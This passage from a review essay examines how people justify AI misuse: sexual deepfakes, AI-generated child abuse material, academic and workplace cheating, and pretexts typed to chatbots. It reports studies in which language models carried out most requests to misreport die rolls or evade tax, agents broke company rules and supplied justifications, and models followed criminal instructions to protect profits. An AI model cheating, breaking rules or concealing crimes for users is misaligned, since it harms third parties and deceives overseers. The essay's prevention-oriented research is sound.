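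Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, found similar explanations among more skilled users. They interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI, recruited from communities that ban non-consensual images. Three said they had made such images anyway. One had grown bored with pornography and said that making a model of a celebrity was just experimenting. This person later tried to take back the admission, which suggests some awareness that others would disapprove.

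A professional tester of AI systems posted sexual images of real people on social media, supposedly to show that the models were unsafe. The posts gave little or no information beyond the model's name, so anyone who came across them would have seen only the abuse. The tester may have believed this explanation, but it would still work as an excuse because it presents the images as a public service.

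### How many people do this, and what reasons they give

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States for a paper published in 2026. As Döring and Le (2026) report, 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent, and 18.0% had viewed such images.

The figures for each country need some care. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, the rates were 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Each country supplied about 2,400 respondents, so the rate for the whole sample should be about 4.1%. Weighting the countries by population would explain the lower figure. With roughly 260 million adults in the US, 55 million in the UK and 21 million in Australia, the average is:

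(2.6 × 260 + 6.1 × 55 + 3.5 × 21) ÷ 336 ≈ 3.2

Hedrih doesn't mention any weighting, so this is a guess, although the match is close. If it is right, the 3.2% mostly reflects Americans, and the British rate is nearly twice as high.

Other surveys have produced very different rates. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, put perpetration at 1.8% across ten countries. Flynn and colleagues cite their own earlier survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, in which around 8% admitted to it, but that survey counted digitally altered images of any kind. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, say there is limited systematic data on how common such harms are. The 2026 survey also asked about what people had done since turning 18, so it largely misses students under 18 who use a classmate's photo.

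The reasons people gave match the interviews fairly well. Hedrih reports that people who created images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or were showing off, while those who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. More respondents reported sharing images of men (56%) than of women (41%), which is unexpected because published deepfakes often target women. Pranks like Luca's may partly explain the difference.

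A survey answer such as "as a joke" could be a motive, an excuse or both. Some people find it funny to humiliate a friend, and others may choose the least embarrassing option on the list. The percentages also come from a small group, since 3.2% of the sample is about 230 people and 4.1% is about 300. They show that experimenting and joking are common reasons, but they are too imprecise to rank one excuse against another.

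### Revenge and extortion

Some users want to cause harm and don't need to believe the image is harmless. In Umbach's survey, 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers cited financial gain. At least 66% of creators and 54% of sharers gave neither reason. The true share with harmful aims could be higher, since people have reason not to admit them.

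Eugene, one of Flynn's interviewees, set up fake dating profiles of a former boyfriend who had cheated on him and put fake nude images on them. He said that the man deserved it and that he wouldn't do it to just anyone, an excuse for revenge that Sykes and Matza would call denial of the victim. Eugene wanted the images to cause harm, so a notice saying that they cause serious distress would only have confirmed that his plan would work. He might have paid more attention to a notice about detection, since he had avoided using photos that anyone could trace back to him.

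Extortionists have no use for the excuse that a fake can't hurt anybody, because their scheme depends on the victim's fear. Four of the 15 victims said someone had threatened to send fake sexual images of them to people they knew unless they paid. One of them, Lincoln, refused, and at least one of his friends received the images. Extortionists may have other excuses, such as needing the money, but none of the ten perpetrators in Flynn's study said they had acted for money, so it offers no evidence on this.

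Money can also make it easier not to think about the person in the picture. One creator in Mink and colleagues' study took a paid commission from a client who supplied a folder of photos of a stranger's face. The creator treated the job as ordinary business and never asked what happened to the result. Two other interviewees with comparable skills had turned down similar requests, including one for images of a woman who seemed to be the client's mother or sister.

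### "It isn't real, so it isn't harmful"

The excuse most specific to AI is that a fake image can't do real harm. Flynn and colleagues note that before new legislation in 2023, people used the same reasoning to defend leaving sexual deepfakes out of the law on intimate images in England and Wales.

*The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale* presents a six-item questionnaire that measures how far people accept such beliefs. The scale's developers tested it in three studies with a total of 1,080 people, and the third focused on groups with high rates of perpetration. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.87. If the six questions contribute equally, the average correlation between any two is about 0.53. The questions therefore seem to measure something in common, though a high alpha can't show that what they measure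 is an excuse.

Scores on the scale correlated moderately (usually meaning about 0.3 to 0.5) with what people said they had done and with whether they intended to watch, share or create deepfakes. The developers argue that the beliefs encourage the behaviour, but these correlations, like those in Siponen and Vance's survey of employees, can't show which came first. A short scale is still useful because researchers can give it before and after training, such as the online course *Deepfake/Real Harms*, to see whether people's beliefs change.

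In *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*, a study from Edith Cowan University in Australia, Marns and Hollett (2026) asked 213 heterosexual men how likely they would be to make sexual deepfakes in various fictional situations. The men also answered questions about sexual abuse myths and about four "dark" personality traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism). Men who minimized or excused harm were more willing to make the images. Blaming victims didn't predict willingness, and neither did the dark traits once the analysis accounted for age and education.

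In Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, Hollett calls this promising because attitudes are easier to change than personality. That may be true, but the study didn't involve changing anyone's attitudes, and it measured willingness in invented situations. With only 213 men, it could also have missed a modest effect of victim-blaming. Deon's group did blame the woman in the pictures, but a questionnaire about imagined targets may not detect such blame, because those targets have done nothing to be blamed for. The study is reasonable evidence that men who minimize the harm are more willing to make deepfakes, but weak evidence that victim-blaming is unrelated to willingness.

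Many people who would never make these images partly accept the same excuse. Flynn and colleagues describe a 2024 American survey by Brigham and colleagues in which most respondents thought it unacceptable to create sexual deepfakes. Those who found it acceptable most often said they saw no harm in it. Respondents were more tolerant of searching for sexual deepfakes and watching them, possibly because a viewer is anonymous and far from the person affected. According to Mink and colleagues, nearly half of the respondents believed that what people view in private doesn't affect others.

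Henry, Beard and Given (2026) surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US for *It's still abuse*. Respondents strongly condemned sexual deepfakes overall, but were less critical of images of celebrities than of images of partners, and of images for personal use than of images meant for distribution. Marns and Hollett's participants were also more willing to make images of celebrities than of women they knew.

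Sykes and Matza thought offenders stretch exceptions like these. One of Mink's interviewees defended a friend who made sexual images of people he knew by saying that they were in the style of anime (Japanese animation), and that more realistic ones "could be a little creepy". The interviewee added that what people look at privately doesn't affect anyone else. Yet he had also said that the pictures looked just like the friends they showed. If the public partly accepts private use and cartoon styles as exceptions, a user can draw on them for an excuse instead of inventing one.

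There are good factual replies to the claim that a fake image is harmless. Viewers recognize a real person in it. One victim in Flynn's research learned at work that somebody had opened an account in her name, with real photos of her alongside images of her face on another woman's body. People who see such an account can't easily tell which pictures are fake. An image can humiliate the person in it even when viewers know it is fake. Döring and Le argue that women suffer more from this than men because a fabricated sexual image exposes them to existing double standards about women's sexuality.

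A face swap also harms the person whose body appears in the video, whom the excuse ignores. That person is usually a pornography performer who never agreed to this use of their body. Döring and Le point out that performers' views are largely missing from the debate.

Realism is often part of the attraction as well. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of research, describes an experiment in which 57 people looked at photos of models in underwear or swimsuits. They were told that some of the photos were artificial, and they reported more arousal at the ones they thought were real. The models weren't victims of deepfakes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence. But a user who chooses a classmate because the result will look like her can hardly claim that the image has nothing to do with her.

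The hardest case is an image that its maker never shows to anyone. Objections about reputation and humiliation then depend on the chance that it gets out. That chance is real, because files leak and people change their minds. All ten perpetrators in Flynn's sample had shared their images, although people who volunteer to discuss deepfake abuse may be more likely to have shared theirs. Someone who is confident of keeping the file private could accept all this and still make the image. The remaining objection is that using a person's body for sex without asking wrongs her whether or not she finds out. Many people find that convincing, but it is a moral argument, and a user can reject it without getting any fact wrong.

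A confident notice might also overstate what researchers know about the harm. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) notes that few studies have examined whether sexual deepfakes cause harms distinct from those of other image-based abuse. Designers don't need to settle that question to tell users in a notice that real people suffer.

### "No real child is harmed"

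The same excuse takes a more serious form for AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds such material and works to get it taken down. It assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). It found 3,443 videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

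Nobody appears to have published a study that asks users of AI-generated CSAM how they justify it. The nearest evidence comes from people who viewed other CSAM. One participant in *Identity under threat*, a study of undetected users, reasoned that he did no harm because he never paid for the material or passed it on. In *The Lived Experiences of Men Who Engage in Online Child Sexual Exploitation*, one man said he had come to see anything online as not real. Another wondered how the material could be illegal when it was so easy to access. These men were mostly excusing themselves for viewing photographs of actual abuse. If "it isn't real" could excuse viewing those, it is presumably easier to believe about a synthetic image.

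The argument that synthetic material is harmless also circulates openly. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) trace it to Reddit, forums for people with a sexual interest in children, and some popular science articles. They also cite anecdotal reports that some people in technology companies give sexual images of fictional minors a lower priority for the same reason. Some of the people who would have to write a warning may therefore not be convinced that the material is harmful.

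The philosophical version of the argument is that making and using such material may not be harmful in itself if no real child is involved, and that it might prevent abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children a substitute. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri explored both ideas in 2018, before current image generators existed.

The first part is often untrue, because many AI images show real children. The maker has altered an ordinary photo or used a model adapted to a particular child. IWF analysts counted 202 specialised models on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and child sports celebrities. One victim, whom the charity calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have made models from the pictures of her abuse. Another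 survivor, Megan, feared that altered images could make it look as if she had enjoyed the abuse.

An image of a child who doesn't exist may still come from a model trained on images of real abuse. Researchers found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that developers trained early versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator on data that included some illegal material. LAION's maintainers have since updated the collection. The concern therefore applies to some models and not others, and most users don't know what data was used to train the one they are using. A notice claiming that every image comes from a photograph of abuse would be wrong, and a knowledgeable user might dismiss the rest of the notice.

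Realistic fakes also harm children who aren't in them. Investigators have to work out whether a picture shows a child who needs rescuing, and each convincing fake takes time away from cases where a child does. This objection applies however the image was made, as long as it is realistic and circulates.

The second part of the argument, about prevention, is harder to settle. The IWF says there is no evidence that AI-generated CSAM reduces offending. It cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who had used CSAM, in which 44% said viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with children and 37% said they had sought contact afterwards. These figures are alarming, but they come from people who chose to answer a survey before AI images were common, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how many would have sought contact anyway. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, by contrast, mention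 population studies in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, was associated with lower rates of sexual offending. Those studies compare whole societies over time, and many other things changed in the same years.

Researchers don't know whether synthetic material raises or lowers the risk of contact abuse, so a message that presents either as fact goes beyond the evidence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that the dangers clearly outweigh a speculative benefit, and that anyone who calls the material harmless needs extraordinary evidence. They leave room for research into some carefully controlled synthetic material for treatment, provided that it doesn't show real children and isn't derived from images of them. This exception does not justify what people now generate at home.

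It is similarly uncertain how much these beliefs contribute to offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the evidence for a direct link as scant. *Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors*, an analysis that pools earlier studies, did find that distorted beliefs differed significantly between people with a sexual interest in minors who had offended and those who hadn't. But many of those beliefs, such as the idea that children can consent, go well beyond "it isn't real", and people may adopt them after offending.

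Some users may not think they need an excuse. *Trust and Relationship Development Among Users in Dark Web Child Sexual Exploitation*, a review of research on abuse forums, describes an analysis of one message board where justifications were more common than excuses. This suggested that members considered sexual contact with children unpopular but not wrong. A warning about harm is unlikely to change the minds of people who think this way. It is more likely to influence people like the many men in *The Lived Experiences* who knew that what they were doing was wrong and felt torn about it.

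Mistakes about the law are easier to correct than beliefs about harm. In a 2024 British survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, 40% of adults either believed that AI-generated CSAM was legal or weren't sure. It is illegal in the UK whether or not it looks real. American law is less simple, because a federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated material, though not its production. A notice about legality would therefore have to vary by country, but in the UK at least it can state plainly that the material is illegal, for users like the man who took easy access as a sign that it was allowed.

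IWF analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums advise one another against online services such as Grok's image generator, because the companies keep records that could identify users. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. These offenders run models on their own computers, where no company can show them a notice, so a notice in a mainstream product will mostly reach people who are less experienced or less careful.

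## Cheating through AI, and how vague instructions make it easier

Students and employees who use AI against the rules seldom hurt anyone as directly as people who make sexual deepfakes, so their behaviour is easier to excuse. It is also easier to study. Surveys and interviews have recorded their excuses, and laboratory experiments have shown that the way people give a machine instructions affects how many of them ask it to cheat.

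### How students justify it

In *It's OK Because* (2026), Kim, Toyama and colleagues interviewed 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities who used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes. The students shared their chat logs, 14 also shared the course's AI policy, and five shared the essay they had handed in. The researchers counted 23 justifications for their AI use.

The most common justification was that the assignment was "busywork" with nothing to teach. Several others are techniques of neutralization. One student reasoned that a chatbot's text wasn't another person's idea, so copying it wasn't stealing from anyone. Another said that any plagiarism was the AI's. A third condemned the condemners by pointing out that the teachers never looked at the assignments. Students also said they lacked time, which resembles the defence of necessity, though one of them only wanted more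 time with a girlfriend.

Seven of the 23 justifications are claims to authorship, which have no close counterpart among Sykes and Matza's five techniques. Students said the work was theirs because they had the idea, chose the sources, directed the AI, trained it to sound like them, or checked, paraphrased or used only parts of its output. These claims are hard to rebut because each is partly true. But supplying the idea does not prove authorship, since a client who briefs a ghostwriter does that too.

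Fifteen of the 20 students moved between justifications during the interview. One said that using AI against a teacher's ban was lying and wrong, but that they would do it anyway. The same student said that using AI mattered less in a class they only wanted to pass, and that it was more ethical if they meant to get something out of the task. Kaptein and van Helvoort's ordering of excuses suggests that a notice answering the busywork excuse would have left this student with several others.

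Kim and colleagues concluded that students mostly used these justifications to explain what they had already done. Some hadn't thought about the ethics until the interviewer asked. A student who opens a chatbot out of routine may therefore not have an excuse in mind that a notice could rebut. The interview may also have prompted some of the excuses, because being asked about right and wrong for an hour can make people feel they should defend themselves.

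Other students felt guilty but kept using AI. One wanted to obey a teacher who had banned it completely, and used it anyway. The student thought the ban only created "moral conflict". A warning could likewise make users feel guilty without stopping them.

The chat logs also showed a weakness in self-reports. A few students said AI use was acceptable as long as they didn't copy and paste, but their essays contained pasted text, which two of them hadn't realised.

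Kim and colleagues recruited only students who used AI for writing, so their sample is weak evidence about students in general. Lavik, Ness and colleagues surveyed 426 students at the University of Bergen in Norway and concluded that the students took a principled, ethical stance on AI in academic work. Both findings could be right, since Kim's students also had principles and several broke them.

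### Which students cheat more

Surveys have linked these excuses to cheating with AI or intending to. In *Examining business students' intentions to misuse ChatGPT*, Goyal, Chauhan and Motiwalla surveyed 413 business students in India who had already used ChatGPT for assignments. Every technique of neutralization they measured was associated with a stronger intention to misuse it. Severe formal penalties, the certainty of shame and moral beliefs were associated with a weaker intention, but the excuses mattered more. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hawdon, Costello and Reichelmann that linked AI cheating to making excuses, having friends who cheat and feeling less guilt.

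In *AI's learning paradox*, Theoharakis, Mylonopoulos and Papadopoulou surveyed 226 graduate business students in the UK between April and July 2024 about their behaviour as well as their attitudes. Their measure of misconduct included failing to disclose AI-written text, disguising it to avoid detection and knowingly breaking university policy.

| What the survey measured | Correlation with AI misconduct |
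|---|---|
| Habitual use of AI | 0.65 |
| Moral disengagement | 0.59 |
| Past misconduct without AI | 0.43 |
| Belief that the AI policy is clear | −0.11 |
| Belief that the university enforces the policy | −0.31 |

Habit remained the strongest predictor after the researchers controlled for the other factors. Moral disengagement was also more closely tied to AI misconduct among students who had cheated before, much as Minor found for petty misbehaviour.

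These correlations come from a single questionnaire, a weakness they share with Siponen and Vance's. Most respondents also admitted to very little misconduct, and the average score was 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. Goyal and colleagues measured only intention.

Students rated the rules 4.07 out of 5 for clarity but only 2.94 for enforcement. A clear policy weakened the link between moral disengagement and misconduct only when students also believed that the university enforced it. If that holds for AI products, a notice that merely restates a rule will have little effect on people who already know the rule and expect no consequences.

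### When the complaint about the rule is fair

Some people who say the rule is unclear are right. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Stone, 2025) surveyed 733 undergraduates and described them as using AI amid mixed messages and contradictory policies. One of Kim's students had a syllabus that allowed AI for generating ideas, and took this as permission to paste AI-generated text into an essay. The instructor probably didn't mean that, but the syllabus didn't rule it out. One of Kim's co-authors, who teaches, needed several attempts to write a policy that expressed what they wanted.

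A student who honestly misreads a policy has no guilt to neutralize, and might stop after reading a clearer syllabus. A clearer syllabus should have less effect on a student who is making an excuse, such as the one whose teacher had banned AI outright, because that student already understood the rule.

The same problem arises at work, on a larger scale. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 respondents, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. It also cites 2025 IBM research in which only 37% of organisations had policies for managing AI or detecting unauthorised use. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, since an employee may hide AI use because it is forbidden or because colleagues might think it lazy.

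Some of the blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) felt, with particularly good reason, that they had to choose between using AI secretly and working more slowly. Three used it on their own laptops to protect themselves. One participant with some supervisory responsibility knew colleagues were using AI and did not object, so the excuse that nobody minds can also be true.

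Employers may still have good reasons to ban AI tools. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. But an employer who wants disabled staff to stop using outside tools would probably achieve more by supplying an approved tool than by adding a warning.

There is less evidence on how employees excuse forbidden AI use than on how students do. Huang (2026), in *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage*, proposes studying employees who use unauthorised AI to help their employer, but describes only expected outcomes so far. Siponen and Vance's results on appeals to higher loyalties give some reason to expect that excuse to matter.

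### The die-roll experiments

Students who cheat with AI can take credit for the essay while blaming the machine for the plagiarism. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested whether some ways of instructing a machine make that kind of evasion easier.

They used a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw ten die rolls, reported the numbers and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

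In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had to instruct a simple program to report them. A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants in the machine conditions choose whether to use the program. About half did, and they behaved almost exactly like the people in the first experiment who had to use it.

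| Condition | What the participant did | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Entered each result | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

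In the first experiment, 68% of people in the training-data and goal conditions cheated at least partly, compared with 15% in the other two (an odds ratio of 12.6).

The dial increased cheating, but the 15% honesty rate in the goal condition makes the increase look larger because Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they set the dial all the way to "maximize accuracy". Even a setting one step away counted as dishonest. Participants didn't choose at random, although random choices would have produced nearly the same honesty rate (one in seven, or 14%). Between a third and a half of the dishonest group cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. That is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial, or about twice what chance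 would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

### Why vagueness protects self-image

Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that lying makes people morally uncomfortable. People don't like to see themselves as dishonest or have others see them that way, and many will give up some money to avoid it. An interface can reduce this discomfort without changing what the person gains by lying.

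A participant in the rules condition who wants the full 60 cents must spell out the lie by telling the machine to report a 6 when the die shows a 1. In the training-data condition, the participant picks an example and the machine continues the pattern. A participant with the dial only has to ask for profit, which is acceptable in itself, and the program misreports the rolls to increase it.

Suppose a participant would give up 40 cents to avoid feeling like a liar. Reporting all sixes earns only 25 cents more than telling the truth, so this person stays honest. If turning a dial feels only half as bad as stating the lie, they would give up only 20 cents to avoid it, so cheating becomes worthwhile even though they are no greedier and their view of lying hasn't changed.

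Economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang called this kind of latitude "moral wiggle room" in 2007. In one of their experiments, people chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger and could decide whether to find out what the stranger would get. Many chose not to find out and took the larger payment for themselves, although most people who knew the consequences from the start chose the fair division. Apparently many people will risk being unfair if they can avoid knowing that they are.

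Plausible deniability is the outward version of wiggle room, where other people can't prove what a person intended. An interface offers more of it when an honest user could have entered the same input as a dishonest one. The dial offers more than the list of rules because a person who chose "maximize profit" can say they never told the AI to lie.

Participants probably weren't just confused about what the machine would do. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict how a program trained on each example set would behave, and the most common predictions were correct. Changing the labels on the dial made little difference. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The self-image explanation fits the behaviour well, but the experiments don't confirm it directly.

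Another possible explanation is that some interfaces offered people a dishonest option. A dial with a position marked "maximize profit" presents cheating as a normal setting that the designers expected people to use. The training-data condition also offered dishonesty as a ready-made choice, whereas participants in the rules condition had to come up with it themselves. The experiments can't separate the effect of this offer from the effect of vagueness. Removing the option would address both explanations, but if the offer is what matters, making users spell out their wishes would be less important.

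Vagueness also doesn't explain the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected that drop. Lying may be easier when a machine enters the false numbers, even if the person specified each one.

### What people ask for in ordinary language

Most people now instruct AI by typing a sentence, so the results for ordinary language are more relevant to current products than those for the dial. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and for a human helper, and also reported die rolls themselves. About 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, judging by what the writers said they expected the chatbot or human to report. That is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% for the dial.

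Independent human readers, however, judged that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. The readers may have been too suspicious, or some participants may have hinted at cheating and then declined to admit it, as one would expect if vague wording offers deniability. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that people may understate dishonesty when describing their own instructions.

Even the higher figure is well below the rate for the dial, although a chat box also allows people to be vague. This partly supports the explanation based on ready-made options, since an empty box doesn't suggest cheating. Writing a sentence may also force people to decide what they want. The comparison is imperfect because these participants saw sample instructions, some of them dishonest, and completed all three versions of the task.

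The participants were not reliably more willing to ask a chatbot to cheat than to ask a person. Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax task. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human helper to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

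In the Max Planck Institute's summary, Zoe Rahwan says that AI creates a "convenient moral distance" and can lead people to request things they might not ask of other humans. The comparison with humans goes a little beyond the evidence, because the very large differences were between ways of instructing a machine, and nobody in those experiments gave a vague goal to a human. A manager who tells an accountant to "make the numbers work" has much the same deniability.

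Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a program they had set up in advance. In others, groups using such programs were better at reaching a shared target. Committing to a plan beforehand seems to keep people from reacting angrily to what others do during a game. In the die-roll task, nobody provokes the participants and the only temptation is money, so these results don't contradict those of Köbis and colleagues. They suggest that what people delegate, and how, matters more than whether a machine is involved.

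### Whether the agent goes along with it

To test whether dishonest instructions would be carried out, Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to other people and to AI models, and paid the human helpers a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, humans complied 42% of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In the tax task, humans complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%.

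In the tax results, the human helpers and the machine refused to cheat equally often, each declaring the full income in 35% of cases. But the humans compromised in another 39% of cases by hiding only part of the income, while the machine did so in just 4%. A human helper with a conscience may limit the damage without refusing.

People may also seek out agents that will cheat. In a supplementary experiment, participants chose a human or machine agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. If users of AI products behave similarly, a company that makes its model more honest will lose some dishonest users to competitors.

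The researchers also tried to make the models refuse by adding a message to the instructions. They wrote three versions and put each in one of two places, which made six variants:

1. A general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity.
2. A specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest.
3. A specific prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances."

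Each message went into the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. Without any of these messages, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly became honest under all six variants. The other three mostly kept cheating under five of the variants and stopped only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message.

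Across the four models, that variant had an odds ratio for compliance of 0.008. A model that had complied 98% of the time would comply about 28% of the time, as its odds would fall from 49 to about 0.39. The same variant worked best in the tax task. The other messages also worked fairly well there when placed at the end of the user's text, except with Llama. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect on tax cheating.

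Köbis and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because a company can't write a separate prohibition for every way of cheating. The test was also fairly small, with 55 instructions in the die-roll task and 76 in the tax task, and it covered only the models' behavior. Participants wrote their instructions before the researchers added any prohibition, so the results can't show whether a person who saw one would have withdrawn the request.

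### Newer models and agents

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and no published study seems to have repeated these experiments with current models. Research from 2026 on related tasks suggests that the differences between developers' models are now very large. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) is a randomised experiment in which AI agents worked in teams with a peer that was silent, honest or dishonest.

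| Model | Cheated with a silent peer | With an honest peer | With a dishonest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This experiment examined peer influence rather than obedience to a dishonest user, so its rates aren't comparable with those of Köbis and colleagues. It does show that newer models aren't consistently more or less honest than older ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice, but its successors never cheated in this experiment.

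Whether a model complies also depends on the offence. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that resisted, so the same model may help someone cheat for small sums but refuse to help conceal a serious crime. The difference in seriousness could also explain why all four models that Köbis and colleagues tested were generally less compliant about tax than about dice.

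Agents that pursue a goal over many steps may give users even more deniability than a dial. In the purchasing task described in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents had to weigh a company rule about certified vendors against saving the company money. They often treated the rule as one consideration among others, and openly justified breaking it. If a manager asks such an agent only to cut costs, the agent might break a rule and supply an excuse for it, even though the manager had thought of neither.

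### Making users say what they want

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions. This means making users say what they want done. A tax assistant could ask for each source of income and each deduction, instead of offering a slider for the size of the refund. An agent with a broad goal such as cutting costs could ask which rules it must follow, and check with the user before breaking one.

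Köbis and colleagues cite Rytr, a writing service against which the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order in December 2024. Users gave it a vague idea for a review, and it added specific claims that were false, so a user could post the result without making up the lies themselves. A more careful tool would ask what the user bought and what happened, and write only from the answers. Someone who had never been a customer would then have to make up the details.

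The same approach could address the authorship claims that Kim's students made. A writing assistant might ask whether the user wants comments on a draft or a finished text to submit under their own name. Students who say they only used AI to "organize" their thoughts would have to pick one. Nobody appears to have tested this, and students in a hurry might click whichever answer gets them the essay.

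The improvement would probably be smaller than the gap between the dial and the explicit rules, because most chatbots already take written instructions, and about a quarter of people asked for cheating when giving them. The change is likely to help most where users now give instructions through a slider, a preset or a broad goal. It could also inconvenience honest users, who might reasonably want a machine to work out the details.

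Keeping the task easy to do without AI may also help reduce cheating. After trying each method, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. People may not feel the same about writing a long essay, which takes far more effort than reporting ten numbers.

Applying the lesson to sexual deepfakes takes more guesswork, because the die-roll participants had at most 25 cents to gain and no identifiable victim. Some undressing sites let users choose from a menu, so a student never has to say what he is doing to a classmate. Having to state who is in the photo and whether she agreed would remove some of that comfort. But the operators have little reason to ask, and a committed user could lie about her consent.

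## Excuses and pretexts addressed to the model

A student who tells an image tool that his classmate agreed to the picture, knowing that she didn't, is giving a pretext, a claim he makes only to get the tool to comply. If he says the picture is just a joke, he may well believe it, which makes it an excuse. Other users who say the person in the photo agreed are telling the truth. The company sees only what users type, so it can easily turn away an honest user or help a liar.

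### True reasons, pretexts and excuses

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are a nurse and asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A nurse who finds a confused patient with an empty packet has a true reason. A man who has never worked in a hospital and wants to harm a relative is using a pretext. A nurse who has been taking tablets from the ward might send the same message to find out how many she can safely take, and feel that her training makes this acceptable. She has an excuse, even though she told the chatbot the truth.

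These cases differ in whether the stated reason justifies the request and whether the user believes it does. The patient's condition justifies the question. The man knows that his story doesn't justify his request, while the nurse who takes tablets wrongly believes that her training justifies what she is doing. Checking whether users work at a hospital would catch the man but not her, and it would also miss a nurse who planned to poison somebody.

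In many cases, the user's reason is true for only part of the request. A graduate student who studies online fraud might ask for fifty ready-to-send scam emails aimed at pensioners. Her research could require an explanation of how such emails persuade people, and perhaps a few samples, but it doesn't require fifty working emails. She may partly want to see whether the chatbot will write them. Her reason is an excuse or a pretext for the part her research doesn't need, so a designer could have the chatbot help with the rest. The AI tester in Mink and colleagues' study is a similar case, since testing a model's safety doesn't require posting sexual images of real people.

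Asking what the stated purpose requires doesn't always help a model decide whether to comply. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong et al., 2026) discusses a post from a public security forum in which someone asked how to get around a limit on login attempts, saying they were testing their own website. That may well have been true, and a thorough test might include this step, but the study's experts still classed the request as high-risk and thought a model should refuse it, presumably because the answer would work on other people's websites too.

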